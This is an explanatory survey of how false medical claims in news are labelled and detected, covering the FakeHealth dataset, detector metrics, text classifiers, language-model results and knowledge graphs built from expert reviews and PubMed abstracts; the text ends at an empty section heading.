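# Detecting false medical claims in news with knowledge graphs and background knowledge

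## False medical claims in news and the ways to detect them

A false medical claim in the news is a statement about a treatment, a test or a disease that the medical evidence contradicts or does not support. Some last for decades. *Health Misinformation in Social Networks*, a survey by Papanikou, Papadakos and colleagues (2024), traces the belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism to a fraudulent 1998 article in *The Lancet*. Experts can check claims one at a time, but this is slow and expensive, so computer scientists have tried to automate the work. Some programs learn the wording of misleading articles. Others compare an article's claims with background knowledge, meaning medical information from outside the article.

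In late August 2019, the website Feature Remedies published an article claiming that ginger is "10,000x more effective at killing cancer than chemo". It was shared more than 800,000 times in about a month, according to *Claim that ginger is more effective than chemotherapy for cancer treatment*, a fact-check by Science Feedback, a non-profit that asks scientists to review popular claims. The article relied on a real study from Georgia State University, which tested ginger extract on prostate cancer cells in dishes and in mice. Tumours in the treated mice grew about 56% less, but the study did not compare ginger with chemotherapy. One of Science Feedback's reviewers did, using published figures for a single line of prostate cancer cells. Halving the cells' growth took 250 micrograms per millilitre of ginger extract and 6 of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, which makes ginger about 40 times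 weaker by this measure.

The number 10,000 seems to come from somewhere else. The Quint, an Indian news site, traced it to one sentence in a laboratory paper on 6-shogaol, a compound in dried ginger. In that paper, *6-Shogaol Inhibits Breast Cancer Cells and Stem Cell-Like Spheroids*, Ray, Vasudevan and Sengupta (2015) grew breast cancer cells both in flat layers and in floating clusters that resemble cancer stem cells. They wrote that Taxol, a common chemotherapy drug, had no effect on the clusters even at 10,000 times the concentration of 6-shogaol. Their measurements do not support this. In one cell line, 6-shogaol halved the survival of the clusters at about 40 micromolar, and the highest dose of Taxol they tried was only slightly more, at 50 micromolar. That dose is 10,000 times the dose of Taxol that halved the survival of the same cells in flat layers, so the sentence probably compares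 Taxol with itself. In the flat layers, Taxol was about 1,600 times more potent than 6-shogaol.

Much misleading health news is hard to detect because it starts from a true finding and changes only a few words. Testing Treatments' *Observational Studies* describes a health writer who reported that frequent fish consumption "was associated with" a 50% lower relative risk of dying from a heart attack. The editor found this wordy and changed it to say that women who ate fish five times a week "cut their risk" by half. The study had only observed who ate fish and who died. The fish may have protected the women, or women who eat a lot of fish may differ in other ways, and the edit removed the second possibility.

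Saying that a drug cuts risk "by half" can also mislead. In an example from Poynter's (2016) advice to fact-checkers, a disease strikes two people in a hundred without a drug and one in a hundred with it, so the drug cuts the relative risk by 50% but the absolute risk by one percentage point. Such faults are common. Journalist's Resource reported that Noah Haber and fellow reviewers compared widely shared news articles with the health studies behind them and judged that 48% of the articles overstated the findings and 58% had at least one substantial inaccuracy.

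### HealthNewsReview.org and its ten criteria

The most thorough attempt to grade such faults by hand was HealthNewsReview.org, a website that reviewed American health journalism from 2005 to 2018. Its founder, Gary Schwitzer, had run the medical news unit at CNN. He took his method, with permission, from Media Doctor Australia, a project at the University of Newcastle. The site reviewed only stories about interventions, such as drugs, devices, operations, screening tests and diets. Schwitzer (2024) recalled that its reviewers covered more than 2,600 news stories and 600 news releases.

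Two or three people reviewed each story. In 2011 the team had half a dozen freelance journalists and more than two dozen doctors and health services professionals, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Mixed Grades for Medical Coverage* (2011). Each reviewer signed a statement that they were independent of industry. The reviewers marked the story satisfactory, unsatisfactory or "not applicable" on ten criteria, and the share of satisfactory marks determined its rating, from zero to five stars.

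The table puts the criteria in plain words, hardest first. The percentages come from the counts for 1,854 stories in Schwitzer (2013), in *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide*, and leave out the "not applicable" marks. (For availability Schwitzer prints 76%, but the counts give 73%.)

| What a good story does | Stories that did it |
|---|---|
| Discusses what the intervention costs | 30% |
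| Puts numbers on the benefits, and not only relative ones | 34% |
| Explains the harms and how often they occur | 35% |
| Shows a grasp of how good the evidence is | 39% |
| Compares the new approach with existing alternatives | 43% |
| Uses independent sources and identifies conflicts of interest | 55% |
| Makes clear whether people can get the intervention yet | 73% |
| Establishes what is really new about it | 78% |
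| Avoids disease-mongering, such as treating baldness or shyness as an illness | 78% |
| Does not rest solely or largely on a news release | 92% |

Only some of these criteria concern truth. A story that omits a drug's price is incomplete but not false. Some journalists also thought the criteria were an unfair measure of journalism. Maggie Fox of NBC News, whom Nieman Lab quoted when the site closed, objected that they required very long stories and made no allowance for the word limits in many newsrooms. Vox, the outlet with the highest average score, readily publishes long stories. Schwitzer refused to cut spending on the three-reviewer system. The money ran out in December 2018, and he took the site down in 2022.

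### What a "fake" label measures

To train a detector, or to test one, researchers need articles with labels. In 2020 three computer scientists at Pennsylvania State University saw that HealthNewsReview.org had left behind a large supply of expert judgements, and turned them into a dataset by the name of FakeHealth. Dai, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer*, collected the reviews from December 2009 onwards, the text of the articles under review, and the Twitter posts about them. One part of the dataset, HealthStory, holds 1,690 news stories from media such as Reuters Health. The other part, HealthRelease, holds 606 news releases from universities, research centres and companies. (For releases, the last two criteria ask about funding and conflicts of interest, and about sensational language.)

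Dai and colleagues labeled an article "fake" if it scored below 3 out of 5 stars and "real" otherwise, a rule they adapted from an earlier dataset of political and celebrity news. Under this rule, 472 of the stories (28%) and 291 of the releases (48%) are fake. Two stars meant that an article satisfied between 21% and 40% of the criteria, so when all ten criteria applied, an article had to satisfy at least five to be labeled real.

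FakeHealth's labels measure the quality of reporting. False statements can lower a story's rating, but they are probably not the main reason for low ratings. A story about a new drug could describe a trial correctly, quote the scientist who led it and contain no false sentences, yet still be labelled fake. If it left out the price, harms, alternatives, absolute numbers, limits of the trial and a second source, it would fail six of the ten criteria. A thorough article with one badly wrong statement could lose only a mark or two and still be labelled real. According to Nieman Lab, *The Guardian* averaged 2.29 stars over 42 reviews, which puts its average reviewed story below the threshold for real news. Those stories may well have been poor, but they are very different from stories that promote bogus cures.

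Dai and colleagues defend the below-3 rule by showing that the ten criteria correlate only weakly with one another, so that each captures a separate aspect of an article. This is a reason to think that the criteria are distinct, but not that each bears on whether the article is true or that they matter equally. Schwitzer never believed that they had equal weight. Afsana, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles*, took reviews from the same website and kept them as ten separate judgements of quality, which seems closer to what the reviewers meant. But the label "fake" remained in use, and later detection papers such as *SOMPS-Net* (2021) repeat the below-3 rule.

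Labels from fact-checkers come much closer to measuring falsity, because fact-checkers assess individual claims. But they choose claims that are popular or topical, so datasets built on their work are small and lean towards famous cases, a bias that *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) describes. Fact-checkers' verdicts also don't always match. Science Feedback rated the ginger claim "unsupported". Duke (2019), in *Fake News*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, answered a slightly different question, whether a scientific study had *found* ginger to be 10,000 times more effective, and the answer to that is clearly no.

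Such differences matter when labels are merged. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, brought 36 datasets of short claims under one scheme, in which mostly false content becomes "false" and unproven claims become "unknown". One rumour about ginger could plausibly end up in either class, depending on who checked it. They also had eight experts read a sample of 1,230 claims from 29 of these datasets and decide whether each claim could be judged. Some claims are too vague to judge as written ("The senator said the earth is flat" doesn't identify the senator). All eight agreed that at least half of the claims were impossible to judge without a search for further evidence.

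The easiest way to label articles is to rate each publisher as reliable or unreliable and give all its articles that rating. This method scales well. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) used it to label 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers assess news outlets. But unreliable outlets also print true stories, and a program trained on such labels may learn only to recognise the outlet. *Emotion Cognizance Improves Health Fake News Identification* (2019) built a health dataset with 500 articles from reputable sources such as CNN and 500 from known misinformation sites such as BeforeItsNews, and verified each one by hand. This should catch wrongly labelled articles, but a program could still tell the two groups apart by their outlets' house styles.

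### Triples, graphs and missing facts

A text classifier is a program that learns from labelled articles to predict a label from wording alone. It holds no facts about ginger, but it might label the ginger article fake because of phrases like "10,000x" or "killing cancer" if these were common in the fake articles in its training data.

The alternative is to store facts, usually as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Science Feedback's reviewers accept that ginger reduces nausea in patients undergoing chemotherapy, which gives (ginger, relieves, nausea). Two related facts are (chemotherapy, causes, nausea) and (chemotherapy, treats, cancer). Together, these triples form a small knowledge graph, in which ginger, nausea, chemotherapy and cancer are the nodes and the relations are the labelled links between them. Real medical graphs have thousands or millions of links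 and often rest on an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its concepts relate (for instance, that prostate cancer is a kind of cancer). Dai and colleagues proposed filling such a graph from the HealthNewsReview.org reviews.

A path is a chain of links that connects two nodes. The toy graph has a path from ginger to cancer, because ginger relieves nausea, chemotherapy causes nausea, and chemotherapy treats cancer. A connection between two things therefore proves very little by itself, and a program has to take account of what the links mean.

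To check the article against the graph, a program must first turn its sentences into triples, a step called relation extraction. "Ginger kills cancer" becomes something like (ginger, cures, cancer), and the "10,000 times" is lost because a plain triple has no place for it. Entity linking then matches each phrase to the right node, such as "chemo" to chemotherapy, which is harder than it sounds. CIMPLE Explorer, a public interface to a large knowledge base of fact-checks, lists General Electric among the entities in its entry for the ginger claim, probably because "GE" is a common abbreviation for ginger extract. A checker that relied on this link would look up the company's effects on tumours instead of ginger's.

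Suppose the linking works and the program looks up (ginger, cures, cancer), but the triple is not in the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact missing from the graph is false, so the program rejects the claim, correctly in this case. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so the program cannot give a verdict.

A closed-world checker wrongly rejects true claims that are missing from the graph, and medical graphs always have gaps. If nobody had entered (ginger, relieves, nausea), the checker would reject that claim too, even though the remedy can help cancer patients. An open-world checker, however, can reject a claim only if it has evidence against it, such as a rule that the claim breaks or a negative relation, which states that something does not hold, as in (ginger, does not cure, cancer). Somebody has to add these rules and relations, and medical sources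 record what works far more readily than what does not.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 health articles, of which 100 contain a false claim. It flags 120 articles, and 80 of those contain one. The other 40 are false alarms, and the detector misses 20 articles that contain a false claim.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are false claims, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. A detector can push up either one at the expense of the other (flag everything, and recall is perfect), so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

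F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In this example it is 94%, counting the 80 hits and the 860 sound articles that the detector did not flag. That is only four percentage points higher than the 90% that a program would score if it never flagged anything. On HealthStory the same program would score 72%, because 1,218 of the 1,690 stories are labeled "real".

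Verhoeven and colleagues warn that F1 depends on how common false claims are in the test set. If the same detector is run on 500 articles with false claims and 500 without, and it still catches 80% of the former and raises false alarms on the latter at the same rate as before, its F1 rises from 0.73 to about 0.87, even though the detector has not improved. Some papers also report macro F1, the average of the F1 for false items and the F1 for true ones, which is 0.85 in the original example. F1 scores from different papers may therefore be barely comparable.

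AUC, the area under the ROC curve, avoids part of this problem. Most detectors score each article before anyone sets the threshold for calling it false, and AUC is the chance that a random false article scores higher than a random true one. Suppose three false articles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false article with a true one, and the false article scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on the threshold or, on average, on the mix of true and false articles, but it also does not measure how many false alarms a detector will raise in use.

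### Three views of how to build a detector

Researchers disagree about what a detector should use to judge claims. Some favour text alone, arguing that misleading articles differ enough in their wording for a classifier to catch them without any medical facts. Others want the program to compare each claim with facts stored in a knowledge graph, so that it can also show which fact decided the verdict. A third group would have the program search for relevant studies or guidelines and give them to a language model to judge the claim, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Many systems combine these approaches. For example, a text classifier can take facts from a graph as extra input, and a search can return triples from a graph along with documents.

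## The case for learning from text alone

Many of the faults in health news are misleading wording, such as "cut their risk" instead of "was associated with", or omissions. A database of medical facts does little to detect these faults, because every fact in the story may be correct. A text classifier analyzes the wording directly, so it can in principle detect them.

A text classifier can also score any article on any topic. It doesn't need to extract claims or link them to nodes in a knowledge graph, so it avoids linking errors such as mistaking ginger for General Electric. When a new disease appears, researchers can retrain the classifier on recent articles without waiting for anyone to enter the medical facts.

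Learning from text alone also takes very little computing power. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) timed a simple classifier for general news on one ordinary processor. Training on 27,177 articles took about 13 seconds. The finished program occupied about 2 megabytes and scored 3,002 articles a second. A news site could therefore retrain its detector every night, although people would still have to label the new articles, which is most of the work.

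### How word counts become a score

The simplest text classifier of this kind is a logistic regression on word counts. The program first splits an article into words and counts them. Verma's version then damps words that the article repeats and raises the value of rare ones. If a word occurs tf times in the article, and df of the N training articles contain it, its value is

(1 + ln tf) × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1)

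The program divides every value by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long articles do not get larger values merely for being long. Here is a made-up case with 999 training articles and an article in which only three words count:

| Word | Times in the article | Training articles with the word | Value | Value after scaling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | 3 | 199 | 5.48 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
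| chemo | 1 | 49 | 4.00 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| killing | 1 | 9 | 5.61 | 0.64 | 2.5 |

Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word points towards "fake" and negative if it points towards "real". The program multiplies each scaled value by its weight, adds the results and adds a constant, here −1.0:

z = 0.62 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1.0 + 0.64 × 2.5 − 1.0 ≈ 1.11

It then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

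P(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.75

The weights come from training. Write x for an article's scaled values, w for the weights, b for the constant, and y for the label, with +1 for fake and −1 for real. The program looks for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × Σ ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b)))

The sum runs over the training articles and grows when the program gives the correct label a low probability. The first term penalises large weights, so the program relies less on a word that happened to occur in a few fake articles. C sets the balance between the two terms.

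Anyone can see from the weights which words raised a score. But single-word counts don't record word order, so "ginger is more effective than chemo" and "chemo is more effective than ginger" get the same score. Verma also counted pairs of neighbouring words, which recovers a little of the order.

### Phrases, context and prompts

A convolutional network replaces each word with a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Small filters slide along the text, and each one responds to a certain kind of short phrase wherever it occurs. One filter could therefore respond to both "kills cancer" and "destroys tumours", even though they share no words. The network usually keeps the strongest response from each filter and combines these responses into a score.

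Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use much wider context. They adjust the numbers representing each word according to the other words in the passage, so "cure" has different numbers in "miracle cure" and "no evidence of a cure". Developers first train them on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then fine-tune them on labelled articles. They take longer to train than simpler models. For general misinformation on social networks, *Tackling misinformation in mobile social networks* reports 83% accuracy for logistic regression after six minutes of training, 91% for a convolutional network after an hour, and 92% for the transformer BERT after two and a half hours.

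A large language model doesn't need this training on labelled articles. A user can give it the article with an instruction and perhaps a few labelled examples. Such a model doesn't rely on wording alone, because it also learned medical facts from its training text. It might use those facts to reject the ginger claim even if the article were well written. Without retrieval, however, it has no source that a reader could look up.

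### Scores on FakeHealth and on single criteria

The first results on FakeHealth, whose labels measure the quality of reporting more than truth, date from 2020. On news stories, Dai and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.719 from a logistic regression on single words, and 0.798 when they added the publisher's name. A convolutional network reached 0.814 from the text. These scores are well above chance, but the models were not usable detectors. The single-word model classified 66.5% of the articles correctly and the convolutional network 74%, while never flagging an article would have been correct for 72%.

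News releases were harder to classify. Single words gave an AUC of 0.703, and the convolutional network did no better. Adding the publisher's name raised the AUC by less than 0.01, probably because the releases came from so many institutions. The best result, 0.809, came from a system that also used replies on Twitter.

Dai and colleagues also tried to predict each of the website's criteria separately, using logistic regression on single words and parts of speech. The AUC ranged from 0.524 for novelty to 0.861 for costs, both on news releases. This range makes sense because an article that discusses costs probably contains a dollar sign or a word like "insurance". Whether a treatment is new depends on what existed before, which an article that exaggerates the novelty is unlikely to mention.

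In *An Empirical Assessment of the Qualitative Aspects of Misinformation in Health News*, Zuo, Zhang and Banerjee (2021) of Stony Brook University built another dataset from the same reviews. They recovered 1,119 of the original articles (740 stories and 379 releases) and kept six of the ten criteria. They dropped novelty and disease-mongering because these require medical knowledge of the specific topic. For each criterion, they compared models based on word counts with six transformers. The table shows their best macro F1 scores beside the AUCs from Dai and colleagues, but the two measures are not comparable.

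| Criterion | AUC, stories (Dai) | AUC, releases (Dai) | Best word-count F1 (Zuo) | Best transformer F1 (Zuo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Availability | 0.764 | 0.543 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Benefits | 0.667 | 0.768 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Quality of evidence | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Harms | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Existing alternatives | 0.641 | 0.682 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

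A program that always gave the more common answer would score between 0.34 and 0.44, so the models learned something, but not much. Surprisingly, models based on word counts beat the transformers on four of the six criteria. Zuo and colleagues suspect that the transformers had too little data. The researchers had discarded articles from the larger class to balance the two, which left roughly 270 articles for training on the cost criterion. Most of the transformers also processed only the first 512 word pieces of an article, and more than half of the articles had over 512 words. But a transformer that could process 4,096 word pieces did not do significantly better, perhaps because journalists put the essentials first.

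Newer models can do better on a related task. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), language models checked 139 clinical trial abstracts against a standard reporting checklist with nearly 85% accuracy. However, abstracts are much shorter and more uniform than news stories.

### Language models without retrieval

The largest recent test on health news is MM-Health, a set of 34,746 articles by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generation to Detection*. About 5,800 of the articles come from four earlier datasets, mostly on COVID-19. Five language models wrote the rest, which are versions of those articles based on short summaries. About four in five articles are labelled reliable.

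Zhang and colleagues report macro F1 separately for reliable and unreliable articles. When a test set contains only one class, a single mistake makes the F1 for the absent class zero, so macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5 unless the model is perfect. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored 0.499 on reliable articles by human writers and 0.334 on unreliable ones from the text alone, which means it correctly classified more than 99% of the reliable articles and about half of the unreliable ones. Among 1,000 articles in the dataset's proportions, it would flag about 100 of the 200 unreliable articles and a handful of the 800 reliable ones, for a precision above 95%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 0.66.

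GPT-4o missed far too many unreliable articles, but nearly all the articles it flagged were unreliable. It may have missed some because it wasn't told how the dataset separates reliable from unreliable articles. The open model Llama 3.2 caught about a third of the unreliable articles with no examples. Five examples, too few to teach it much medicine, raised that to about 60%, and it still recognised nearly all the reliable articles.

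Tests of later models mostly use social media posts, which are shorter than news articles and often cruder. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) had four medical professionals label 950 Brazilian messages about vaccines. GPT-5.1, with eight examples in its prompt, reached a macro F1 of 0.786. A logistic regression that used numbers computed from each message by a language model, instead of word counts, reached 0.791. GPT-5.1 caught more of the misinformation but also wrongly flagged more messages, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 61%, compared with about 71% on both measures for the logistic regression.

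*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 21 language models on Reddit posts about cancer. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, at 0.896, but the much older GPT-4o reached 0.891. Because this gap is so small, the remaining errors may have more to do with ambiguous posts and disputable labels than with the models.

It would be a mistake to expect the same scores on full articles. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information on social media, found that most language models did far worse at finding errors in a long text than at judging a single claim, though Gemini 2.5 Flash kept most of its performance. Verdicts can also vary from one attempt to the next. Schmitz (2025), in *Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information*, asked four chatbots about one unreliable article. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both marked it as unreliable at first, but ChatGPT-4o did not repeat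 its accurate assessment when Schmitz tried again. (One article is obviously a tiny sample.)

### Learning the publisher, the topic or the style

Dai and colleagues themselves doubted that wording is enough. They pointed out that journalists check a story against evidence, whereas most classifiers rely on language patterns and so are less sensitive to false news in credible-sounding sentences. For example, if a careful report says that ginger extract was 40 times weaker than cisplatin in a laboratory test, changing "weaker" to "stronger" makes the report badly wrong but leaves nearly everything that a text classifier measures unchanged.

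Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tested Fakebox, a commercial detector for general news, by altering real articles that it had rated as sound. They replaced names, swapped who did what to whom, and spliced unrelated stories together, all by hand. The scores barely changed or even rose. Fakebox also flagged many unaltered real articles, often ones written in an unprofessional style. The paper gives examples rather than a success rate, and Fakebox is an old program, so the test doesn't show how often a current model would miss such changes.

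If classifiers do not learn which claims are true, their high scores must come from something else, and one likely source is the publisher. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that every model performed significantly worse when no website appeared in both the training and the test articles. In a further experiment, all articles from a website shared an arbitrary label unrelated to its reliability. When the same sites appeared in both sets, the models learned these labels about as well as the real ones by memorising the sites.

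Verma's audit found an extreme case of this in a popular general-news dataset whose real articles all come from Reuters and whose fake ones come from other outlets. After Verma removed duplicates and the agency's name, a simple classifier still reached an F1 of 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered this only to 0.93. Those words included some that have nothing to do with whether an article is true, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with pictures.

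Verma then trained models on some topics and tested them on others, with the mix of fake and real articles held constant. The best word-count model fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.94. DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell from 0.999 to 0.69, so the model with the better score on familiar topics was much the worse on new ones. Both still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.965. The trouble was largely that the old threshold no longer fitted, and someone with labelled articles on the new topics could reset it. (These topics also came from different sections and sub-publications, so part of the drop may be due to style.)

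In the next test, on short political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57. That is close to guessing, and no new threshold would have helped. The statements averaged 18 words, compared with 415 for the training articles, so Verma changed the format as well as the source. Even so, a model with any general ability to tell true claims from false ones would be unlikely to do so badly.

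Models trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, on the other hand, did nearly as well as before. Verma's explanation is that the outlets' house styles were stable over the period, mainly 2016 and 2017. If so, a good score on later articles may show only that the outlets haven't changed, and it would be weak evidence that a detector can handle a new disease.

Style can mislead a classifier even when the publisher plays no part. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite items from 16 datasets so that a cue, such as simple or complex vocabulary, matched the correct label in training and the opposite label in the test. The average accuracy of DeBERTa, another transformer, fell from 80% to 6%, far below chance. The accuracy of two prompted language models hardly changed, but it had started at only 54% and 59%. The test is deliberately harsh,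 since real cues are rarely so consistent and seldom reverse completely. A milder version used differences in sentiment, style and topic already present in the data. Accuracy collapsed on several datasets of general rumours and news, but fell by at most six percentage points on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines.

Topic is probably a minor problem in FakeHealth. Dai and colleagues found only marginal differences between the topics of the real and fake articles, apart from a few subjects such as stem cells, where most of the therapies in the news were unproven. The publisher could matter more. They split the articles at random, so the same outlets appeared in training and test, and the convolutional network may have learned an outlet's house style without seeing its name. Only a test on publishers absent from the training data could settle this.

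### Style and source as evidence

Defenders of text classifiers can reply that style and source are real evidence. In FakeHealth, reviewers graded each story on its own merits, and the outlets' averages still differed widely, with 3.87 stars for the Associated Press and 2.82 for WebMD. A model that learns this difference has learned something true about the two outlets. This doesn't hold for Verma's dataset, where the way articles were collected tied the label to the publisher. If 5% of one outlet's articles contained a false claim and 40% of another's did, an editor with time to check only a few articles should take that into account. Verhoeven and colleagues note that moderators and readers may well judge a publisher before they read the article, and that rating whole publishers takes much less computation than rating every article.

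Classifiers can also use evidence about sources without memorising their names. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) describes classifiers trained on 80% of a set of news sources and tested on articles from the other 20%. Those that used only information on how outlets share content with one another, without the text, came within 3% of the accuracy of the best combined model. An unfamiliar site that shares material with known promoters of bogus cures is suspect, even if its articles are well written.

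Writing style can also help identify misinformation. Papanikou and colleagues cite work in which features of style and medical vocabulary helped with formal medical texts. In the WhatsApp data, misinformation had nearly three times as many capital letters as other messages and more than twice as many exclamation marks. But relying on tone can also lead models to make mistakes. In the same dataset, 18 of 20 models flagged an angry message, mostly in capitals, that blamed hundreds of thousands of deaths on a refusal to buy vaccines, although the doctors did not consider it misinformation. Sixteen of the models missed a calm one-line message, labelled misinformation by the doctors, that said China had admitted its COVID-19 vaccines were not very effective. dos Santos and colleagues attribute such misses to insinuation and selective facts, which are hard to detect from wording.

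Style is also easy to change, now that any language model can rewrite a crude article to read like a news agency report. In MM-Health, GPT-4o detected about half of the unreliable articles by human writers but only about 22% of the machine-written versions. This gap probably overstates the effect of style, because the language models worked from summaries and may have left out some of the false claims. Zhang and colleagues had people remove low-quality texts but do not report checking that the false claims were still there.

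A publisher's record is much harder to fake than its style, but it doesn't help distinguish an outlet's good articles from its bad ones. A program that relied only on the Associated Press's average of 3.87 stars would accept the agency's worst stories as well as its best.

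## Turning expert reviews and medical papers into a graph

To check health news against evidence, a detector needs a supply of medical facts. HealthNewsReview.org's reviewers explained every mark they gave, and their explanations often contain background knowledge and corrections. FakeHealth includes 2,296 reviews with ten explanations each, or nearly 23,000 short passages by experts. Dai and colleagues proposed extracting triples from these passages and from the news articles. Using the articles seems risky because they contain the errors that the detector should catch. A triple from one bad article could lead the detector to accept the same mistake in another.

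Nobody appears to have published such a graph since. One reason may be that the reviews contain few medical facts for their number, because many explanations only point out an omission, such as a missing price, which gives no triple about a drug or a disease. The reviews also stop in 2018, so a graph built from them would contain nothing about COVID-19.

### From a sentence to a triple

Suppose a review said, "Despite the headline, ginger does not cure prostate cancer, although it can ease the nausea that chemo causes." A typical program would need five steps to store this sentence's content, and it could make a mistake at each one.

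| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the medical terms (entity recognition) | ginger, prostate cancer, nausea, chemo | Marks only "cancer", so the fact covers every cancer |
| Match them to nodes (entity linking) | "chemo" becomes chemotherapy | Matches "ginger" to ginger ale |
| Find the relations (relation extraction) | (ginger, cures, prostate cancer), (ginger, relieves, nausea), (chemotherapy, causes, nausea) | Takes the first noun as the subject and gets (nausea, causes, chemotherapy) |
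| Handle negation | The first triple becomes (ginger, does not cure, prostate cancer) | Misses the "not" and keeps the false claim |
| Store the triples with source and date | The review's address and its date of publication | Records the day of the extraction, so an old review looks new |

Negation is a particular problem with expert reviews because reviewers repeat false claims to correct them. For example, "The website would have readers believe that ginger cures cancer" implies that the claim is false without using the word "not". The program might then store (ginger, cures, cancer) and cite an expert review as the source.

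### Graphs from medical papers and health websites

Medical papers are a much larger source than the reviews. *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media*, a survey from 2022, argues that medical graphs are more reliable than online content because they are based on research papers and medical reports. That is a good reason to trust the sources, but the accuracy of the triples also depends on the programs that extract them.

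Ernst, Siu and Weikum (2015), in *KnowLife*, extracted 542,689 facts from research papers and from health websites such as Mayo Clinic's. They started with only 467 facts, which they took from UpToDate, a clinical reference work by doctors. Their program looked for sentences that mention both things in a known fact and collected the phrases that connect them. It then scored each phrase for each relation:

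confidence = (sentences in which the phrase occurs with a known pair for this relation) / (sentences in which the phrase occurs with any known pair)

If "is effective against" appeared with known pairs in ten sentences, and in eight of them the pair was a drug and a disease it treats, the phrase's confidence for "treats" would be 0.8. Phrases that scored above 0.3 served as patterns for finding new facts.

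The program then checked the candidate facts against one another. Each relation accepts only certain kinds of things, so a disease cannot treat a drug. Some relations also exclude each other, so a drug cannot treat a symptom that is one of its side effects. (Medicine has exceptions, since overuse of painkillers can cause headaches.) Where candidates clashed, the program looked for the consistent set with the most support. Without these checks, the share of correct facts fell from 93% to 71%, and for "treats" it fell from 90% to 40%.

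The checks would reject (nausea, causes, chemotherapy), because a symptom cannot cause a treatment. They are less useful when both terms are diseases. For example, the program could reverse "A common symptom of sarcoidosis is anemia" and record sarcoidosis as a symptom of anaemia.

The overall figure of 93% is less impressive than it looks. Drug interactions and side effects make up 80% of the facts, and most of these came from neat lists on the website Drugs.com. The other eleven relations have a combined precision of about 81%. Health news is mostly about these harder relations:

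| Relation | Facts in KnowLife | Correct in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Treats | 14,699 | 90% |
| Causes | 47,463 | 80% |
| Alleviates | 4,530 | 79% |
| Reduces the risk of | 4,489 | 76% |
| Creates a risk of | 18,508 | 72% |

Four people judged the samples with the source text at hand, and their agreement was only moderate. Ernst and colleagues did not measure recall, because no complete list of medical facts exists to compare the graph with.

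They also tried adding posts from patients' forums. This raised the number of "treats" facts from 14,699 to 35,803 but lowered their precision from 90% to 57%. Forums are an obvious source of home remedies, but anyone who uses them to add remedies to a graph will have to accept many more errors or check the facts by hand.

Ernst and colleagues traced the causes of 760 wrong facts from the version with forums. About 59% came from finding the wrong term or matching it to the wrong node. In one case, the program took "meds" for an abbreviation of Microcephaly, Epilepsy, and Diabetes Syndrome. Only 3% came from missed negations, but each of these can do more damage because it turns a correction into support for the false claim. A wrong disease name often produces a strange triple that no article will match.

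SemMedDB is much larger than KnowLife. By June 2019 it held about 98 million triples from more than 29 million abstracts in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers. The library's program SemRep extracted the triples. It uses 1,366 hand-written rules to recognise relations; for example, the verb "treat" signals the relation TREATS. Other rules find the subject and the object.

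In *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020) compared the program's output with hand annotations. Under strict scoring, 55% of its triples were correct and it found 34% of the relations in the text. More lenient scoring, which they consider fairer, gave 69% and 42%. If 69% of the triples in the whole database were correct, about 30 million would be wrong. On a standard test about chemicals that cause diseases, 90% of SemRep's triples were correct, but it found only 24% of the relations.

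Users of the database can remove some errors by keeping only triples that occur more than once. *SemaTyP*, a method for finding new uses for drugs, did this with an earlier set of SemRep's triples, reducing them from 39.1 million to 17.7 million. This filter is likely to remove misreadings of single odd sentences, but also true findings that only one abstract reports.

A repeated claim can still be false. Yang, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* that false papers can contaminate graphs built from the literature.

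### Vocabularies, fact-checks and crowds

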